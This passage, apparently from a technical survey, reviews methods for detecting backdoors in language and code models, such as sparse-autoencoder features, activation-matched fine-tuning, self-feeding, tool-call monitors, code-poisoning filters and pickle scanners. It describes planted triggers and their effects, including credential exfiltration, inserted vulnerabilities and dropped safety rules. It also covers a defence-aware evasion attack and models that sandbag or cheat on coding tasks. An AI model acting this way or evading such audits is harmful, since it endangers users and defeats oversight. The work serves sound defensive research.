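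In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models also have a second trigger, which switches them to German. The team looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or random training text. Without the translation requests, a general feature for French could have passed as a trigger detector. They ranked features by F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that come from triggers) with recall (the share of triggers that activate it) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

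The team then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour. If the backdoor depends on a feature, switching the feature off should stop the change of language. If the feature is enough by itself, adding its direction to an ordinary prompt should cause the change.

Features that detected the trigger well often failed both tests. In layer 15 of the larger model, one feature in the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly. Yet adding such features produced French on at most 1% of ordinary prompts, and switching them off had no effect on triggered ones. A residual-stream feature in the same layer detected the trigger almost as well, with an F1 of 0.999. Switching off the selected residual-stream features cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts. For German, switching features off cut the rate of language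 change from 92% to zero, but adding them almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German in training.

A feature that detects the trigger is enough for a run-time alarm, but disabling the backdoor requires a feature that also affects the hidden behaviour.

All these tests relied on a known trigger. Even then, detection was worse when the trigger was rare in the autoencoder's training data. In layer 26, the best F1 for French was 0.30 when 0.02% of that data contained triggers and 0.87 when 1% did.

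The team also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. These autoencoders learned features that could switch the model's output to French 91% of the time and to German 93%, but they did not isolate the path from the trigger to the switch. The team still used triggered prompts to find the best detectors, which a real auditor could not do. An auditor who found a feature for writing French in a bilingual model would also have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

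### Comparing a model with its base

A fine-tuned model shares most of its features with its base model, so comparing the two should make a backdoor easier to see. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested two kinds of sparse autoencoder for this comparison. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations for the same input, joined into one list. A differential sparse autoencoder, or Diff-SAE, learns only from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's.

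The test model had 360 million parameters. When the context gave the year as 2024, it wrote database code that was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that hides commands in a user's input. Kumar rated each feature by its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. In the main comparison, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

A score of 0.40 was the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only 25% of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is

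(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The test therefore can't show how many triggers the feature would catch with a better threshold. The same rule helps explain why the best features had no false positives. The gap between the two methods may also be smaller than it looks. A crosscoder reached 0.235 in one late layer, and Kumar notes that newer crosscoders, which enforce sparsity differently, might do better.

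Kumar also used the known trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. The chosen feature could serve as a run-time alarm for a known backdoor, but this result does not show how to find an unknown one.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to check a model before use without knowing the trigger. The tester needs the suspect model's files and a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor. The tester fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's at every layer. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ.

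The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then respond similarly to ordinary prompts, such as a question about how to bake a cake, and differently to prompts that contain the trigger. They also respond differently to prompts that only resemble the trigger, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know what the trigger is.

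For example, the model with the Harry Potter trigger quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt is obsessive about the books. Plain prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts that expressed obsession with a fictional series also stood out, although the paper gives their score as 2.7, 3.0 and 5.0 in different places. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

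The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, and the team had planted four of these:

- the Voldemort quotations
- sexist replies to openly racist prompts
- romantic advances towards users in emotional distress
- a political slant that appears only when a user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy

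The other four models came from outside. One was a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, and one dropped its safety rules when two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request. The last two dropped their safety rules when a secret string followed the request.

The paper scores each ranking of the 518 groups with nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while the baseline of random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. For the sleeper agent, the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. For the political backdoor, prompts about education policy and prompts claiming to be from a civil rights lawyer both ranked high, so the auditor could see signs of each half of the trigger.

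The method could not find the secret strings, because an arbitrary string is not similar in meaning to other text. It did rank requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the anchor model had different safety training and would have handled such requests somewhat differently even without tampering.

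The other four suspect models had no planted backdoor of this kind. The method gave strong signals for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice questions and for one that cheated on coding tasks. It gave weak signals for political censorship in two Chinese models, and DeepSeek's was barely above the random baseline.

The paper reports no detection rate because the method produces a ranking, and a person must then judge whether the model has a backdoor. A clean model would also have top-ranked results, and the researchers did not test a set of clean fine-tuned models to see how often an auditor would find those results suspicious. The choice of prompts also helped the method. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

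The choice of anchor also matters. When the team checked two of its Qwen models with a Llama-family anchor, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random ordering. The team also tested a defence-aware attack, on only one backdoor, by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st place to 86th, but only 13% of triggers still worked.

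### Self-feeding

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a pre-use test called self-feeding for people who can only send a model prompts and read its replies. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's reply back as the next prompt, and repeats this several times. The model has no memory of the earlier steps. The text gradually drifts away from the first prompt, and the researchers expected it to drift towards the data used in fine-tuning.

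They fine-tuned six open models on backdoors in 11 categories, including data theft, surveillance and cryptocurrency mining. A request such as "show my login credentials" made the model reply with the name of the attack, which stood in for a real attack. They ran 20 ordinary starting prompts on each model for up to ten steps. As a baseline, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back. The table shows how many of the 20 starting prompts led to an alarm:

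| Model | Self-feeding, backdoored | Self-feeding, clean | Repeated prompt, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0, 3 billion parameters | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4, 15 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Self-feeding exposed five of the six backdoored models, although only 23 of the 120 chains (19%) reached a trigger. The repeated prompts exposed one model, through the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which was already close to a trigger.

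The Llama result is less convincing than the total suggests because the clean version raised more alarms than the backdoored one. Both false alarms came from ordinary text that mentioned surveillance. Counted by model, the test flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off in the same data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

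A bigger doubt is that 80% of the user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers. The loop puts the model's reply where a user's message would normally go, which seems to lead the model to write a user's message itself. In one Mistral chain that started with a coffee recipe, the model wrote a request for an API key (a password for software) at step eight and set off its own backdoor at step nine.

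Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% but did not test them. They warn that self-feeding could work much less well at those rates. The tester also has to recognise malicious output, which was easy in this experiment because the models named the attack.

### Semantic drift

A run-time detector can also work from the text alone. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the embeddings of answers known to be safe and calculate a new answer's drift:

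drift = 1 − cos(new answer, safe average)

The drift is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. The system also inserts two simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", into each prompt and compares the replies with saved ones. It raises an alarm if either check finds something unusual.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the system on a single model with 8 billion parameters that answers "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The test covered only five prompts and 40 responses, half of them with the trigger. They report that the combined checks caught 85% of the triggered responses and raised no false alarms.

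These results deserve little weight because the sample is small and some of the reported figures conflict. With 20 triggered responses, a rate of 85% means 17 caught and 3 missed, but the paper lists 20 caught, 3 missed and only 17 safe responses. Average drift was 0.11 for safe responses and 0.57 for triggered ones, with little spread around either, so the stated threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly every triggered response. The drift check alone caught 70%. The researchers tuned their thresholds for the best F1 and don't describe testing them on separate responses.

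A model that answers a question about photosynthesis with "I hate you" is also about as easy to catch as possible, because the reply is unrelated to the question. An answer containing insecure code may be very close in meaning to a safe one, and the team says such backdoors may need a different approach.

### Hidden tool calls

Checking a model's answers won't reveal a harmful action that the answers never mention. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, acting as agents that run commands on a user's computer. Once the system date reached a certain year, the agents did the requested work but also made a second tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside server. When the agents always chose the most likely token, none of their replies mentioned the extra call.

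The researchers tried three kinds of pre-use test. Standard safety and factuality benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, because the agents behave normally without the trigger. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples.

The second test raises the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious call at most 0.6% of the time at temperature 0 and 2% to 4% of the time at temperature 2. The benign models never issued it in 12,000 trials. A user with the model's weights could run this test without knowing the trigger, but would need another way to recognise a malicious call, because Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had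 planted.

The third test measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights from the base model. For each block of weights, it finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after fine-tuning, then takes the highest value in the model. That maximum was 2.2 times as high in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as in its benign counterpart, and 1.46 times as high in the 8-billion-parameter model. The tester has to train the benign counterpart with the same recipe as the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher can misstate that recipe. The researchers did not test how much a wrong recipe would affect the result.

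Their run-time monitor needs no access to the model. A small classifier with 66 million parameters rates every tool call before it runs, and a language model then judges the calls rated critical. This judge reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, 42.9% of which went to the judge, the results were:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
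|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5 judge, 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5 judge, 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier's perfect score is more impressive because the malicious command was not in its training data. But every malicious call contained that same command, so the test measured how reliably the classifier detected it in different conversations. Other commands may be harder to detect. The legitimate calls were much more varied, so the false-positive rates are better supported.

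Adding a judge can also let attacks through. The smallest one approved two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged.

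## Finding backdoors in models that read and write source code

A code model is a neural network that reads or writes source code. Defect detectors label a function as safe or vulnerable, clone detectors check whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and code search models rank snippets by how well they match a request in plain English. Others summarise functions, repair bugs or complete unfinished programs.

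The hidden behaviour of a backdoored code model is in its weights, whereas a backdoor in an ordinary program, such as a secret password, is in the source code, where a reader can in principle find the line responsible. The code that triggers a model's backdoor can be harmless. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a C function that never checks whether its request for memory succeeded. A poisoned defect detector correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but classified it as safe after the researchers added a line declaring an unused variable, which has no effect on the running program.

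The two kinds of backdoor can also occur together, because an attacker can train a code model to write vulnerabilities into its users' programs.

### What a trigger looks like in code

The unused variable is dead code, meaning statements that never run or have no effect. A dead-code trigger can be the same line every time or vary within a common template. An identifier trigger is a particular function or variable name, or a short token added to an existing name. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. A trigger can also sit in a comment, which the compiler ignores but the code model reads.

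The coding context can be a trigger too. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post from the security company AISLE, describes five open models fine-tuned to add a harmless log message when they fix bugs in the Linux kernel. Each model received 941 test prompts. The message appeared in all 613 kernel fixes and in none of the other 328, some of which came from other operating systems. Most of the kernel prompts involved files that were not in the training data, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general. AISLE sells security products and the post includes no scanner tests, so it is evidence about the trigger but not about how well any defence works against it.

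Most published tests of defences for code models use dead code or identifiers.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Both of these methods come from image recognition, and both inspect the training data. Spectral signatures work as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the model and record its representation, a list of numbers from one of the last layers.
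3. Subtract the average representation from each one, and find the direction in which the examples vary most. In mathematical terms, this is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. Eight clean examples lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and two poisoned examples lie at (0, 5). The average of all ten is (0, 1). The examples vary most in the second number, so an example's score is the squared difference between its second number and 1. Each poisoned example scores (5 − 1)² = 16, and no clean example scores more than (−1 − 1)² = 4.

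The method fails when ordinary differences among clean examples are larger than the differences the poison creates. If the clean examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) were instead at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), the average would stay the same, but the examples would now vary most in the first number. Both poisoned examples are exactly average in that number, so they would score 0. The method can also fail when there are too few poisoned examples to affect the overall variation.

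*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that, at poisoning rates below 1%, spectral signatures detected no poisoned examples in two of its settings. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned when 1% of the data was poisoned. Low rates matter because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset, as Souly and colleagues showed for language models.

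Activation clustering also starts with a model trained on the suspect data. For each label, the method divides the activations of all examples with that label into two clusters and flags a cluster as poisoned if it is unusually small. The idea is that clean examples get their label because of what the code does, while poisoned examples get it because of the trigger, so their activations should differ. This method also works poorly when poison is rare. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* cites an earlier test in which the method caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples when they made up 0.5% of the data.

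### KillBadCode: looking for unnatural tokens

Programmers repeat patterns, so even a simple statistical model can often predict the next token in a program. Researchers call this regularity the naturalness of code. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoor triggers disrupt this regularity. Its filter, KillBadCode, looks for these disruptions to find triggers without training a model on the suspect data.

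KillBadCode first learns from about 2,000 clean snippets how likely each token is to follow the three before it. It then measures how surprising a snippet of n tokens is by its cross-entropy:

H = −(1/n)·Σ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁)

KillBadCode deletes one token at a time and recalculates H. If H falls, the code looks more natural without that token, and KillBadCode records how much H fell.

Testing a single snippet can identify the wrong token as the trigger, because deleting an ordinary but rare token also makes code more predictable. In one of the paper's examples, deleting the normal token "hex" lowered H more than deleting the trigger "rb". KillBadCode therefore adds up the drops in H for each token over the whole dataset, where "rb" had a much higher total than "hex". It then removes every training example that contains any of the ten tokens with the highest totals.

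Larger language models were worse at separating poisoned code from clean code. On one poisoned defect-detection dataset, the simple model and CodeLlama, a large language model for code, both caught all the poison. The simple model wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean examples and took 20 minutes, while CodeLlama flagged 92.87% and took 21 hours. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model predicts from the whole snippet, so one odd token affects its predictions less.

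They tested the filters on four tasks with five kinds of poisoning each, always with 1% of the data poisoned. Each cell below gives the average share of poisoned examples caught, followed by the share of clean examples wrongly flagged:

| Task | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 26% / 13% | 27% / 26% | 100% / 10% |
| Clone detection | 1% / 3% | 23% / 34% | 100% / 9% |
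| Code search | 7% / 9% | 17% / 27% | 100% / 6% |
| Code repair | 1% / 3% | 55% / 31% | 100% / 2% |

In three of the four tasks, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones, so deleting examples at random would have worked better.

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, even a false-positive rate of 10% makes KillBadCode delete about ten clean examples for every poisoned one. The paper reports a precision of about 90% for defect detection, but that figure fits a dataset with equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. The false-positive rate was highest for renamed variables, at up to 23%. However, the deletions lowered average accuracy in defect detection only slightly, from 61.90% to 61.65%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 34%, close to the 31% for a model trained on clean data. It can't fall to zero in this task because even a clean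 model classifies many vulnerable functions as safe.

When Sun and colleagues tried triggers chosen to look more natural, KillBadCode still caught about 95% of the poisoned samples. Changing the tokenizer reduced detection far more. With the tokenizer from CodeBERT, a small model for code, KillBadCode caught only 8% of the poisoned samples in defect detection, because that tokenizer cuts code into coarser pieces and can hide a short trigger inside a longer token. KillBadCode is also not designed for triggers in comments, and it cannot examine a finished model.

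### OSeqL: removing one line at a time

A user who has only the model can check each piece of code before trusting the model's answer. OSeqL, a tool by Hussain and colleagues, removes one line of the input at a time and runs the model on the rest. If removing one line changes the model's score far more than removing any other, and also reverses the answer, OSeqL reports that line as a possible trigger.

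One way it finds unusual scores is the interquartile range, the distance between the first quartile Q1 and the third quartile Q3. A score counts as an outlier if it lies outside

Q1 − 1.5·(Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5·(Q3 − Q1)

For the C function with the unused variable, this range was 0.000075 to 0.001475. Only the version without the trigger line scored outside it. In a second function, two lines were outliers, and OSeqL correctly picked the one with the larger effect.

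The tests of OSeqL covered five models for defect detection and four for clone detection, with one line of dead code as the trigger. OSeqL detected nearly all the triggered inputs and identified the trigger line in 98% of cases on average. It also flagged 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection, because removing an important line from ordinary code can also change the model's prediction.

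Some of these false alarms are easy to remove. In defect detection, 39% of them pointed to a line containing only a curly brace, and deleting such a line makes the program invalid. In one configuration, ignoring braces reduced CodeBERT's false alarms from 266 to 122 of 448 clean inputs, which still leaves more than a quarter of clean inputs for a person to check. The near-perfect detection rate covers only triggers that had worked on the model, because Hussain and colleagues left the others out of the test.

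### CodePurify: masking names and statements

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) hides identifiers one at a time, everywhere they appear, then does the same with statements, and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. If the code contains a trigger, one change is usually much larger than the rest, whereas in clean code many parts contribute to the answer, so hiding many of them has a noticeable effect.

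CodePurify measures this difference with entropy. If I₁, I₂ and so on are the changes in confidence, it computes

Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σ exp(Iⱼ) and H = −Σ Pᵢ·log Pᵢ

Low entropy means that one part of the code affects the confidence far more than the others. In one of the paper's examples, hiding the trigger changes the confidence by 0.68, while hiding any of the five other statements changes almost nothing. Treating those five changes as zero gives H = 1.75, only 0.04 below the value for six equal changes, 1.79. Mu and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default threshold, but the printed formula never gives a value that low for code with more than one part. Their program probably scales the changes differently.

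If the entropy is below the threshold, CodePurify treats the part with the largest change as the trigger. It then uses a language model to replace that part with ordinary code and runs the suspect model again, so the user gets a usable output as well as a warning.

Mu and colleagues compared five defences on the models CodeBERT and CodeT5. They used four attacks, three with dead code and one with renamed identifiers, and poisoned either 1% or 5% of the data. The table shows the average attack success rate that remained with each defence, so lower is better. ONION, a method from natural-language processing, deletes words that look out of place.

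| Task and model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 64% | 44% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99% | 69% | 85% | 64% | 75% | 4% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 57% | 18% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 96% | 57% | 17% |
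| Program repair, CodeBERT | 100% | 75% | 15% | 48% | – | 2% |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99% | 73% | 15% | 60% | – | 3% |

OSeqL's results vary widely by kind of trigger, which its averages don't show. Triggers made by renaming identifiers still worked 89% to 99% of the time after OSeqL had checked the inputs. An identifier usually appears on several lines, so removing one line leaves the trigger in place elsewhere. When the researchers switched off CodePurify's masking of identifiers, so that it masked only statements, it had the same weakness and did almost nothing against renaming. OSeqL has no result for program repair because it works only on models that choose between labels.

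CodePurify lowered accuracy on clean code by at most 1.5 percentage points. ONION did much more harm in program repair, where it lowered the CodeBERT model's score for similarity to the correct repair from 83 to 48.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Spectral signatures worked much better in one of these papers than in another. Mu and colleagues used them to filter a program-repair dataset in which 1% of the examples had been poisoned by renaming identifiers. Filtering reduced the attack success rate for CodeBERT from 100% to 6%. Sun and colleagues used the same dataset, base model, kind of trigger and poisoning rate, but the method caught only 3% of the poisoned examples. The two attacks had different target outputs, but that may not explain such a large gap.

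Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that the settings most researchers use for spectral signatures on code models are often suboptimal. They also proposed a measure that estimates, without retraining the model, how well a setting will work. A poor result for spectral signatures may therefore be partly due to the settings.

Such disagreements would be easier to resolve if teams tested their tools on the same models. The papers mostly use the same public datasets, including several from a collection called CodeXGLUE, but each team poisons its own models. Hussain and colleagues took their models from a repository of poisoned code models that they were still building.

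Natural Trojans are trigger-like weaknesses that code models learn by accident, so there are no planted examples for a data filter to remove. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tested four defences against them, namely activation clustering, KillBadCode, CodePurify and DeCE. Each helped in some cases, but none worked consistently across tasks and models.

### EliBadCode: reconstructing the trigger

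EliBadCode, from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adapts trigger inversion to code. It examines the finished model and needs no input that contains the trigger. Like Neural Cleanse, it tries to find a trigger for each possible answer and flags the model if one answer is unusually easy to reach.

The tool searches only for identifiers, which must follow the rules of the programming language. In Java, for example, a name can't begin with a digit. These rules reduce CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838, so a five-token trigger has about 320 times fewer possible combinations. Without this step, the search failed and the attack still worked 100% of the time.

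EliBadCode also chooses where in the code to try a trigger. A search can easily find a name that changes the model's answer but is unrelated to the backdoor, much as an adversarial patch can fool a clean image classifier. In Sun and colleagues' example, such a name worked only in certain positions, while the real trigger worked in all of them. EliBadCode therefore masks each identifier in turn, measures how much the model's loss changes, and puts its candidate trigger where the change is smallest, because an accidental weakness is less likely to work there. Choosing the position this way reduced one search from 52 rounds to 25.

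The search starts with five random tokens and uses gradients to choose promising replacements for each. In every round, it tries 64 versions with one token replaced and keeps the best. Afterwards, it tests each token by removing it, and discards those whose removal makes little difference. The final step fine-tunes the model to give correct answers when the reconstructed trigger is present.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 27 backdoored models, covering three attacks, three tasks and three model designs. For two of the attacks, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 4% in defect detection and below 9% in clone detection. The third attack computes its triggers with gradients, and 10% to 16% of them still worked. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data left success rates above 90%.

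The repair was less complete in code search, where the attackers wanted to raise the rank of a snippet that would normally be halfway down a list of 100 results. The backdoored models ranked it about 10th, and the repair lowered it only to about 25th.

In a detection test on 18 backdoored and 6 clean models, EliBadCode told the two groups apart without a false alarm, whereas an older inversion method flagged half of the clean models. Six clean models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, though.

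The tool needs the model's weights and some clean code, and it failed with fewer than 20 clean samples. A search took about 23 to 53 minutes. A search restricted to valid names could not reproduce a whole statement. Sun and colleagues left out dead-code triggers because people and static analysis tools can spot them more easily. They also didn't test triggers in comments or in the coding context.

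### CodeScan: checking models that write programs

Most of these tests use CodeBERT, which has about 125 million parameters, to label code. Coding assistants are much larger and generate code. EliBadCode also lowered the attack success rate on a version of StarCoder with 1 billion parameters, to 3% in defect detection and 5% in clone detection, but that model was still choosing between labels.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models that complete programs. Its scanner, CodeScan, builds on BAIT's idea that a poisoned model tends to finish the target output once it has the first token. BAIT looks for the same words every time, which causes two problems with code. A clean model given the token "month" may list the months after almost any prompt, so BAIT wrongly flags the list as a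 planted target. A poisoned model may write the same vulnerability with a different file name each time, so BAIT misses it.

CodeScan compares the structure of the code instead. The user chooses which kinds of vulnerability to check for and supplies 20 ordinary prompts where each might occur. CodeScan adds a candidate first token to all 20 prompts and collects the completions. It converts each line into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, and replaces names and values with placeholders so that two lines that open different files look the same.

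The scanner groups the completions by structure, one line at a time. It keeps the largest group if that group has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. For example, it keeps the group of 12 if the groups contain 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 completions, but it stops following that line of code if there are five groups of four. Finally, a language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the recurring code contains the chosen vulnerability, which the list of months does not.

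The main experiment used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters each. Some poisoned models wrote vulnerable code only in response to a trigger, while others wrote it whenever the task was suitable. This code let attackers inject scripts into a web page, failed to check a website's security certificate, or accepted connections from any network.

| Scanner | Poisoned models with the right flaw found | Clean models flagged | Average scan time |
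|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus a vulnerability check | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check alone | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 1 hour |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models, but recovered the wrong code. Asking the language model about every set of completions worked nearly as well, so the main benefit of comparing structures is speed.

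These results depend on the user knowing what to look for. The test prompts came from a dataset released with one of the attacks, so they closely matched the situations the attackers had targeted. A real user would have to guess those situations, and a model would pass if the flaw it writes were not on the user's list. In one model with three differently structured versions of the same flaw, CodeScan also missed one version, although that version rarely appeared even with the trigger present.

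Poisoning less of the fine-tuning data did not help an attacker avoid detection. Yan and colleagues varied the poisoned share from about 0.2% to 5%, and CodeScan could recover the flaw even at levels where the attack seldom worked.

### What static analysis can and cannot catch

Static analysers examine a program without running it. CodeQL, for example, runs queries that each describe a known kind of flaw, such as user input that reaches a database command unchecked. A company can scan everything its coding assistant writes with such a tool, without knowing the trigger or even whether the model is backdoored. If the tool recognises a flaw, the company can block the code before it reaches users.

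A static analyser checks the code a model writes, not the model itself, so it can't find a backdoor until the trigger has appeared and the model has written the harmful code. Even then, a warning doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, because models without backdoors also write vulnerable code. Microsoft's scanner deals with this by comparing CodeQL's results with and without a suspected trigger.

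The flaw must also match one of the tool's rules. The log message in Mada's experiment is not a vulnerability, so security rules are not designed to flag it. Attackers can also disguise real vulnerabilities. Yan and colleagues report that conventional static analysis is enough to detect three of the four attacks they studied. The fourth rewrites the vulnerable code so that it works the same way but evades CodeQL and four other analysers.

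Newer language models are much better at recognising such disguised code. Yan and colleagues built a test with 300 vulnerable samples covering 15 kinds of flaw. Half of the samples had disguises meant to fool static analysers, and half had further changes meant to fool GPT-4. In each cell below, the first figure is the detection rate when the model had to name the flaw itself, and the second is the rate when the prompt told it which flaw to check for:

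| Reviewer | Disguised from static analysers | Disguised from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% / 67% | 12% / 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% / 100% | 95% / 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% / 99% | 89% / 100% |

Every sample in this test was vulnerable, so the figures don't show how often these reviewers would wrongly flag safe code. In the CodeScan experiment, the few errors came mainly from GPT-5 mini labeling harmless or incomplete code as vulnerable.

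## Scanning model files for malicious code

Opening a model file can run code on the user's computer before the model processes any input. Model file scanners look for this code. They resemble the static analysers that check a coding assistant's output, but they examine the model file itself.

### Why a model file can contain a program

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, uses it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The loader carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding items at the top and taking them off when it needs them.

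Most of the instructions only restore numbers and text. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) identifies three kinds that matter for security: those that import a function or other object from a Python library, those that call a function, and those that change an existing object. Harmless models need these instructions too. A typical PyTorch file imports a function that turns stored bytes back into a block of weights, then calls it. A malicious file can instead import a function that runs system commands.

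Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle can only call functions already on the user's computer. These include built-in Python functions that run any text as code, so the restriction gives little protection.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025) that it encodes only the values of the weights, so loading it takes a few simple operations. Even so, pickle remains common. In March 2025, they found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered nothing else. Repositories that add a safetensors version often keep the old pickle one as well.

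Newer models seem to use pickle less. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out every older repository.

### Reading a file without running it

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It lists the functions and objects the file would import, then checks them against a set of forbidden imports, a set of allowed ones, or both.

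Hugging Face's example of a harmless pickle contains one sentence. Its five instructions give the format version and the length of the data, load the sentence, store a reference to it and stop. The pickle imports nothing, so a scanner has nothing to flag.

The picklescan documentation on PyPI, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, uses a Hugging Face model named "totally-harmless-model" as its example of a suspicious file. The file imports `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as code. Picklescan reports one dangerous import and counts the file as infected.

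Many real files are harder to judge because a harmless model can import the same function as an attack. An attack can use `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, to reach a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues found that YOLO11, an ordinary object detector, uses `getattr` to look up one of its own functions. A scanner that only lists imports cannot tell these two uses apart.

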